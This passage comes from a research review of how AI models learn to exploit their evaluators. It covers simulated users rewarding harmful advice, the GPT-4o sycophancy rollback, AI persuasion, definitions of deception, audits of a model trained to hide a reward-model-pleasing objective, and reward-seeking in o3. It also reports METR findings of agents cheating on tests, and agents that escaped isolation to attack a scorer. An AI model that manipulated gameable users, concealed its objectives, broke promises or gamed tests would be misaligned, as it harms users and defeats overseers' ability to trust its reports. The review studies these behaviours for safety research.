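which doesn't contain p(c). With β = 0.1, the 0.7-point advantage of encouragement multiplies its odds by exp(7), or about 1,100, for every user whom the policy recognises as gameable. This holds whether they make up half of all users or one in ten thousand.

Real training may not reach this optimum. Training can reinforce the behaviour only if the policy encounters gameable users and happens to encourage them. A network also uses the same parameters for everyone, so what it learns from the majority affects how it treats the rest. Whether 2% is enough in practice has to be tested experimentally.

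### What the model learned from simulated users

Williams and colleagues built four kinds of conversation in which they expected user feedback to reward harmful behaviour.

| Conversation | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal | Encourage them |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |
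| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | The user's question reveals their opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model whose safety training made it behave well in almost all of these conversations. Other language models played the users and scored its replies. After each round, the researchers labelled especially high-scoring conversations as thumbs-up and especially low-scoring ones as thumbs-down. They then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from individual examples labelled good or bad instead of from comparisons between examples, and collected new conversations with the updated model.

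The harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. They also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

For the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only some of the users gameable. A short background text made these users seem gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and made the others seem independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the background text didn't describe the gameable users as gullible.

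Targeting makes the behaviour hard to find. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. General test questions are unlikely to contain the personal details that trigger the harmful replies. Even when all users were gameable, the scores often changed little.

The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done during training. The model almost always justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good. The researchers warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply.

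### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. But the model did better on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on them would have thought it had become safer. One would expect this if the safety examples and the tests both lack the cues that identify a gameable user.

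The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before each update. In some versions, they gave the judge a simple instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale of harm. In another, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often failed to flag this, and users would probably find it harder to detect than a false confirmation. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge flagged most of the harmful replies, yet the model still learned to produce them. It had trained only on borderline replies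 that the judge passed, but its own replies became more harmful than those.

### What simulated users leave unproved

The experiments show that a policy can learn through training to exploit a small group of users if they reward harmful replies and the policy can recognise them. They don't show how many real users would reward such replies. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users gameable, and they admit that the advice conversations were unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action then had a good experience. A real person's character is also harder to infer than one described in a background text.

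The experiments also don't test how a chatbot might slowly influence someone who returns every day, because the conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers tried up to ten, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much.

Williams and colleagues chose not to train on real users because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They cited Wen and colleagues' study of human evaluators to support their results, but later criticism of that study's reading-comprehension experiments makes this support weaker than it looked in 2024.

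### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case with real users is OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's fullest account. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

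OpenAI's update combined several changes, including new uses of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked good when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

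A small change in the weights given to reward signals can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 points lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.5 points higher on users' ratings. If the main signal has a weight of 0.7 and the ratings 0.3, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.06 points lower. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.02 points higher. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

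OpenAI's tests missed the problem. None of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy, and its automated tests of other qualities looked good. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but this trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users rate agreeable answers too highly in training, they will do the same in a trial, so the trial was prone to the same error as the reward signal it was supposed to check.

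Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the positive results from users and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over behaviour problems even when the metrics are good.

The evidence against the thumbs ratings is plausible but incomplete, because OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed this signal and left the other changes in place. OpenAI's accounts also leave unclear how new the signal was. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it regularly uses such ratings to teach its models, and it blamed the update on too much attention to short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, understood the second statement to mean that OpenAI had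 used the ratings as an additional reward for the first time. In remarks reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he said that including them at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

Later models do not seem to have become steadily more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time. They did not examine how the companies trained these models, so the result doesn't show whether any company stopped using thumbs ratings.

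### Public votes as a target

Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, ranks chatbots by the votes of visitors who compare them. A high rank is good publicity, so companies have a reason to optimise for the votes directly. In 2024 the site's operators added terms for length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula, much like the b·s term for a rater's bias. Length had the largest effect, and some chatbots changed rank after the adjustment for style.

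This adjustment removes only the features somebody has thought to measure. It may also remove some real quality, because a longer answer is sometimes more useful.

In April 2025 Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second on the leaderboard. The score came from an experimental chat version that differed from the model Meta had released for download. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version for human preference. When they tested the released model, it ranked far lower. Tuning a model for votes can therefore raise its rank considerably, but the ranks alone don't show how much of the gain came from style and how much from better answers.

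### How agreement affects users

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when people ask a chatbot about a quarrel. It first compared 11 models' replies with human advice. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The study also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by other forum members to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

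In their second study, 804 people read about a quarrel from the writer's point of view, followed by a reply that either supported or criticised the writer. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 1 point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In the version published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with a total of 2,405 people and reach similar conclusions.

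Training on these users' ratings would therefore reward the answers that left them with a less balanced view of their own behaviour. The main limitation of the experiments is that no group went without AI advice, so they show that sycophantic advice is worse than frank advice in these respects, but not that it is worse than no advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann included a group without a chatbot. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. For each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot first. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. But people who talked to it moved away from their initial leanings, and the gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions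 shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. The chatbot also made them more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

Few experts had expected this. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, it did less to bring people's decisions together. Sycophancy therefore had a harmful effect in their experiment too, but the useful information in the advice outweighed it. A chatbot may have less neutral information to offer about a private quarrel, because it hears only one side. Cheng and colleagues also found that their sycophantic version was less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

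The studies seem to disagree about what users want, possibly because they compared different levels of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues compared a typical level with very little, and people preferred the typical level. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical level with a much higher one, and people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested versions across this range. Users trusted an objective version less than the ordinary one (average ratings of 3.73 and 4.26) and were less satisfied with it, but they did not rate two more sycophantic versions significantly differently from the ordinary one.

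If this pattern is general, training on users' ratings would push a frank chatbot towards agreement, and the pressure would weaken once the chatbot was about as agreeable as current models. Flattery can also backfire when it becomes obvious. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users stopped trusting the chatbot's praise when they noticed it would validate any position, though only about 1.3% of the discussions examined raised this problem.

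Ratings from a single conversation may miss effects that build up over time. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. They report that sycophantic AI gives people immediate emotional support and changes how they approach their closest relationships. A thumbs rating records the emotional support but not the change in how people approach those relationships.

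### Training a chatbot to persuade

Unlike sycophancy, which confirms what people already think, persuasion changes their views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how optimising a chatbot for persuasion affects its accuracy. Almost 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation.

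Researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method, best-of-n sampling with a change of opinion as the proxy, made open models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive but reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The gain in persuasion was much smaller for commercial models.

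Instructions had a larger effect on accuracy. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be persuasive. But with this instruction, only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A language model with web search rated the claims' accuracy, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

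Across all the conditions, persuasion increased with the total number of claims, and false claims did not seem to add anything beyond that. One model, when told to invent information, made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims probably arose because a model runs short of reliable facts when it tries to produce as many as possible. The reward neither favoured nor discouraged them.

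Adapting the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, which is somewhat reassuring about personalised persuasion. This result is consistent with the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, because different users in their simulations rewarded opposite replies, whereas a well-supported political argument may work on most people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared newer models with skilled people. The table shows how far each group moved opinions relative to a chat about an unrelated topic.

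| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. Giving them practice against the AI, and showing them what it would have written in their place, did not significantly improve their results. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers restricted it to the length and speed of the debaters' messages. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12.

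The AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser increased it by 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. These experiments did not test repeated persuasion, which a user who returns to the same chatbot might experience.

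### Persuading with evidence or exploiting a bias

Changing someone's mind is exploitation only when their response doesn't depend on the quality of the evidence. The participants who became more accurate after talking to Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot had learned something, even though the chatbot flattered them.

In the 2026 persuasion experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims, with a correlation of 0.05. They may have had no way to check the claims during a chat, so this alone doesn't show a cognitive bias. But an agent rewarded for changing minds could benefit from people's inability to tell true claims from false ones, as the robot hand benefited from its camera angle.

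The number of claims can also mislead. Suppose a listener begins undecided and treats every claim as independent evidence that multiplies the odds in favour of a policy by 1.05. Twelve claims raise their confidence from 50% to 64%, and 37 claims raise it to 86%. But if the same chatbot could have produced 37 equally good claims for the other side, the listener can infer from the number only which side the chatbot was arguing for. A careful listener would therefore give weight only to the content of the claims.

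Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell whether their participants used the number of arguments as a shortcut for judging how strong the case was, which would be a bias. But each claim may also have added some real information, or a longer list may have been more likely to include the one argument that mattered to a particular person.

A chatbot can lead people to false beliefs by selecting one-sided evidence, even if they reason well from it. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model of a user who updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. A sycophantic chatbot can still draw this user into a spiral, in which each validation leads to a bolder version of the idea, which the chatbot also validates.

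## Must an agent understand its evaluator to exploit it?

Selecting an agent by its score is enough to make it exploit an evaluator it doesn't represent. Dezfouli and colleagues' go/no-go adversary, for example, had no information about people's responses. But an agent that represents its evaluator can exploit weaknesses it was never rewarded for exploiting, and can change its behaviour as soon as it gets new information about the scoring.

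### Habit, implicit model and explicit reasoning

At least three mechanisms could make a chatbot agree with users' mistakes. Agreement may be a *habit* that training reinforced because it scored well, with nothing in the network representing the rater. The chatbot may have an *implicit model* of its evaluator, which is internal activity that tracks what the evaluator likes and influences the answer, though the chatbot never mentions it. Or it may use *explicit reasoning*, working out how someone will score the answer in its chain of thought, the text it writes before answering.

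*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *reward-seeking* only for a policy whose representation of its grader guides its behaviour, which excludes habits, however much reward they earn.

Researchers can't tell the three mechanisms apart from the answers alone, because all three produce answers that score well on the same training examples. Shapira and colleagues found that agreement rose and fell with the reward, but this rules out only simple ignorance. To learn more, researchers have to change something and see whether the behaviour changes.

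| Mechanism | What happens when the agent gets new information about the scoring, but no new rewards | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | It behaves as before | Information about the evaluator makes no difference |
| Implicit model | It adapts without mentioning the evaluator | Altering the internal representation of the evaluator changes the behaviour |
| Explicit reasoning | It adapts, and its reasoning mentions the scoring | Altering the reasoning changes the behaviour |

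The boundaries are not sharp. The model that Williams and colleagues trained encouraged harmful urges only in gameable users, so it must have represented some difference between those users and others. It could have represented only a few cues in the text that correlated with high scores, and not what the users would approve of.

A model's explanation of its behavior is weak evidence if it comes after the fact. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. Someone asks a language model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then asks for the number several turns later. Suppose the model always writes its most probable next word until that question, and picks its words partly at random only when it answers. Repeated games are then identical up to the final answer, yet the answers can differ. So the model can't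 have settled on a number earlier, even though its answer reads as if it had. It could make up a reason for flattering someone in the same way. Reasoning that comes before an answer is better evidence because it can influence the answer, but researchers still have to check that it does.

### Is a sycophantic answer deceptive?

Whether exploitation counts as deception depends partly on whether deception requires intention. Park and his co-authors say it does not. The definition they applied to Cicero in *AI Deception* requires only a systematic pattern of false beliefs that serves some aim other than truth. In an appendix, they accept that whether today's systems have beliefs or goals is controversial, but argue that people can identify deceptive behaviour without settling the matter. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also leaves intention out, following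 researchers of animal behaviour, who face a similar problem.

Ward and colleagues do require intention in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), but they define it by what an agent would do in other circumstances, so nobody has to read its mind. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, set out the definition. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition if:

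- S intentionally causes T's decision or action;
- T believes the proposition, and it is false;
- S does not believe the proposition.

An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would act differently if it observed that the claim was false. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose one policy over another. This is the case if some other policy would have been just as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed.

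Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a chatbot agrees and gets a thumbs-up. One such answer isn't deception under Park's definition, but a regular pattern of agreeing with mistakes is, if training for approval explains the pattern. The survey lists sycophancy among its examples. This case doesn't fit the definition perfectly, because the user already held the false belief and the chatbot only strengthened it.

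Under Ward's definition, the user's false belief is clear, but the chatbot's own belief is harder to establish. If it tells everyone that the capital is Sydney, it is just mistaken. But if it answers "Canberra" whenever a user asks neutrally, there is good reason to say it doesn't believe what it told this user.

The remaining question is whether the chatbot intended to cause the thumbs-up. The test is which answer it would favour if the user were going to approve of any answer. If correcting the user would then be just as good for the chatbot, it agreed in order to win approval, and the answer was deceptive by Ward's definition. If the chatbot would still favour agreement, approval was not its reason, and the definition doesn't count the answer as deceptive.

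Ward's definition therefore distinguishes a habit of agreeing from a policy that pursues approval, even if both give the same answer. Knowing that the chatbot was trained on approval doesn't settle which one it learned, because the trained network may agree whether or not approval is at stake. Starace and colleagues avoid this problem by assessing intention from an algorithm's design. By that standard, a chatbot built to earn approval might count as intending to gain it, whatever happens inside the network.

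The user leaves with the same false belief in either case, so the broader definition is better for assessing harm. The narrower one is more useful for predicting what the chatbot will do elsewhere. A chatbot that agrees out of habit would keep agreeing with a user who wanted to hear corrections, while one that pursues approval could start correcting that user. Shkolnikov similarly considers Park's definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse for explaining why a model gave an answer.

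Shkolnikov also proposes a test of whether the benefit of misleading someone influences a model's behaviour. In a simulated stock market, a model that has traded on inside information protects its gains by denying it, while a model that hasn't done so gains nothing by falsely confessing. A general tendency to make errors would produce both falsehoods, so if a model favours only the false denial, the benefit probably plays a part. Even so, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that attributing beliefs and intentions to a language model can be much harder than attributing them to a person or an animal.

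### A model trained to please an imaginary reward model

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues controlled what information a model had about its evaluator. They first trained it on documents about supposed biases of reward models. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), there were 52 of these biases, all false. Two examples were that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate and that they give higher ratings to Spanish answers containing the name of a colour. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the biases but not others, such as the one about colours. Finally, they trained it to conceal what it was doing.

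The model went on to exploit biases it had only read about. Habit can't explain this, because training had never rewarded those behaviours. The model must have combined what it had read about reward models with a general tendency to do what they were said to score highly.

*AuditBench* (2026) recounts how four teams who didn't know about this objective then investigated the model, and three found it. Their methods included searching the training data, testing the model with unusual prompts and examining features of its internal activity.

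Other researchers have since tested new methods on an open replication built from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. *Diff Mining* looked for words that the extra training had made more probable, and found words related to at least a third of the 52 biases. On Spanish text, it found names of colours.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, gave the replication extra weights that they switched on only after it had answered. They trained these weights to produce an honest review of the answer, using no examples that contained the invented biases. The replication never admitted to exploiting a bias without the extra weights, but with them it flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited one and cleared 95.3% of those that didn't. One review included the explanation "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically". An ordinary Llama model with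 no information about the biases flagged 46.1% of the exploiting answers, so many of them looked odd even without that information. But the ordinary model could not have identified an invented preference for country populations, so the replication must have retained that information while it denied using it.

A model built this way can show that a behaviour is possible, and it lets researchers test auditing methods against a known answer. It can't show that ordinary RLHF produces models like this one, because the designers supplied both the information about reward models and the practice in using it. Shkolnikov warns against treating a strategy that came from the training data as one the model developed independently.

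Auditors' success in finding planted biases may also overstate how well they would find natural ones. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an automated auditor questioned models with planted biases and found the bias much more often in models whose chains of thought openly used it (a correlation of 0.79). A bias that never appears in a model's reasoning would probably be harder to find.

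### Changing a model's information about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for reward-seeking in a real training run, the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3. They used checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) from before any safety training.

They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, an automated grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents never described an AI acting on the preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

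The researchers needed the grader and the leaders to disagree. In earlier trials, the documents described only one authority's preferences, and models sometimes inferred that other authorities shared them. A model that followed the grader might then have been trying to serve its users.

Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool. They could finish the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each copy broke it and the odds ratio calculated from the two rates.

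| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

If the model just had a habit of breaking or keeping promises, the rates would have been similar in both copies. Instead, the late checkpoint's behaviour depended heavily on its information about the grader. The pattern was the same in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify records. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence grew during training on average across 14 tests, but the evidence for growth was mixed in two of the four main tests.

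The researchers checked the method on two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning until they cheated on coding tests. On one style choice, the grader's preference shifted the behaviour of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points before that training and 86 points after it. The shift for Kimi K2.5 grew only from 2 to 15 points, so learning to cheat doesn't always make a model much more sensitive to its grader.

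The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the researchers intended. Both sets made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often, possibly because all the documents discussed honesty.

In the experiment, information about the grader affected the late checkpoint's behaviour, but either an implicit model of the grader or explicit reasoning about it could explain this. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about grading in 30 to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%, so they took some of those actions without stating any reasoning about the grader.

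The best evidence for an implicit model of the evaluator comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, which Højmark and colleagues review. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was representing a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned one. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, as one would expect if it had been using that representation to earn reward.

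### Capable agents and the tests that score them

A model can reason more about scoring during training without cheating more. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) reports that over part of o3's reinforcement learning, the model reasoned more and more about how it might be graded or monitored, even in a task where the total length of its reasoning hardly changed. Yet successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very rare. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a related change, in which a model increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions.

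In the record-falsifying task, written reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of this training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or had only stopped writing it down.

In two investigations, METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, studied more recent systems. Automated tests scored the systems in both, rather than reward models trained on people's judgments, so the results are evidence that the systems attend to scoring, but not that they exploit anyone's biases.

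In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up.

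| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. The cheating alone doesn't show what caused it, since a habit from training could also produce it, but METR also observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment.

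More direct evidence of explicit reasoning comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included their reasoning. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and not by a search for the answers. Faults in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, so those agents could pass only by cheating. METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and its data missed a small part of the activity.

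The agents were partly wrong about the scorer. They reasoned that it would check how they had obtained an answer as well as whether the answer was correct, and they put much of their effort into getting around the first check. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had not implemented that check, and the agents could have passed with answers they had worked out within hours. An agent with no model of the scorer might have exploited the test sooner by submitting those answers and learning from the result.

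## Can exploitation be prevented?

Designers can reduce exploitation, but they have no reliable way to prevent it on tasks that depend on human judgment. Exploitation requires a consistent error in the evaluator and enough training for the policy to find it. Designers can therefore limit training or try to remove the errors by repairing the reward model, helping raters, or replacing human judgment with a check of correctness.

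### Limiting the optimisation

The usual way to limit exploitation is a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. In practice, it may do little more than stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of different sizes and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A larger penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point. But at any given distance, the penalty widened the gap between the proxy reward and the gold reward, because it raised the proxy reward without measurably raising the gold reward. The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

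If the result holds generally, choosing β is another way of choosing when to stop. In the three-answer example, even the best possible penalty raises mean true value only from 0.54 to 0.57, while a policy that gave only good answers would reach 0.70.

A KL penalty can also discourage useful changes, because it lowers the reward for any unlikely wording, good or bad. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that this restricts the policy too much.

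### Knowing when to stop

Since the proxy reward doesn't show when a policy begins to get worse, developers need some other sign.

One option is to track the policy's scores on separate tests. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a tool that does this on platforms running many training jobs and stops jobs that seem to be over-optimising. In a simulated mix of healthy and reward-hacking runs, 98% of the runs it flagged were reward hacking, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the healthy ones. Simpler rules, such as stopping when the training loss levelled off, either flagged far too many healthy runs or caught only half as many of the reward-hacking ones. Nobody has validated the tool on real training records. It also depends on tests that don't share the proxy's errors, and OpenAI's trial of its GPT-4o update failed because it lacked such a test.

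Miao and colleagues look for a sign inside the reward model. They train it to compress each answer into a list of numbers, h, that keeps information about people's preferences and discards the rest. They then measure how far an answer lies from the answers that the model wrote before reinforcement learning:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of h among those earlier answers. If the earlier answers are normally distributed, D² follows a known distribution, and the researchers flag any answer whose distance would occur less than 1% of the time. A growing share of flagged answers is the signal to stop. The researchers also use the distance as a penalty during training, as an alternative to the KL penalty.

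Across four language models and 15 datasets, reward-hacked answers consistently appeared as outliers. But GPT-4 labeled which answers were reward-hacked, so the result provides little evidence about biases that GPT-4 shares. An answer may also be an outlier because it is unusually good. And if the earlier answers contain a lot of flattery, more flattery may not stand out.

The covariance formula implies that true value rises only while higher-scoring answers are still better on average. A developer could check this more directly by asking experts to assess about 100 of the policy's current answers and comparing their assessments with the proxy's scores. In the three-answer example, the correlation between score and true value falls from about 0.75 before training to −0.08 at β = 0.5 and −0.9 at β = 0.2. With 100 answers, the estimated correlation has a random error of around 0.1, which is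 small enough to detect a fall this large but too large to find the exact point where true value stops rising. The method works only if the experts notice flaws that the raters missed.

### Using several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and takes the average or the lowest score. If each model's error has a part that all the models share and a part of its own, averaging k models leaves an error variance of

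Var(shared error) + Var(own error) / k.

If only one of five reward models gives the persuasive wrong answer a score of 1.5 and the other four correctly score it 0, the average is 0.3. The good answer scores 0.7, so the wrong answer no longer gets the higher reward. But if all five models learned from raters who found the wrong answer persuasive, they may all score it 1.5, and averaging them is then no better than using one model.

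Miao and colleagues credit Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) with showing that ensembles of reward models can effectively mitigate reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues are more cautious in their title, *Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. One reason to expect some reward hacking to remain is that developers often train the models in an ensemble on the same comparisons, so the models can make the same errors.

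### Training on known exploits

In adversarial training, developers search for answers that a reward model overrates, add them to its training data as losing answers, and retrain it. He and colleagues did something similar with the six suspected biases they had found in RM-Mistral-7B, such as padding and undue decisiveness. They took human comparisons, kept the winning answers unchanged, and had GPT-4o rewrite each losing answer to display one of the biases. The reward model then had to learn to prefer the better answer even though the other displayed a bias it was suspected of favoring.

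As a control, they trained each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows scores on RewardHackBench, a reward hacking benchmark.

| Reward model | Before | With ordinary extra data | With targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

The targeted data helped, but ordinary data alone produced 60 to 71% of each gain. On a second benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, targeting mattered more for the first two models. For example, the targeted data added 5.5 points to RM-Mistral-7B's score, while the ordinary data added 1.1.

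These benchmarks use fixed answers, so they can't show whether a policy would find new errors in the repaired model. Baldo and colleagues tested this with their counselling model. They built about 15,000 comparisons in which the losing reply showed at least one of 20 behaviours that the policy had learned to exploit, and the winning reply showed none. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons and retrained the reward model.

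A policy trained against the new reward model still improved at first and then got worse while its reward kept rising. Its exploits were mostly different from the earlier ones. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on test comparisons, 78.5% and 78.6%, so this standard measure did not show what had changed.

The way the researchers chose the winning replies may have contributed to this result. Each reply had to score above the 75th percentile on the original reward model, so the winners may have contained exploits that weren't on the list. The experiment also covers only one task and uses private data. Still, patching the reward model was not enough in this experiment, which is the most direct test of that approach.

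### Removing one bias at a time

When designers know that a reward model overrates a feature, they can subtract the feature's contribution from the score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can replace one bias with another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from its score for every 100 tokens it wrote. They repeated each setting four times.

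| Measure | No length penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
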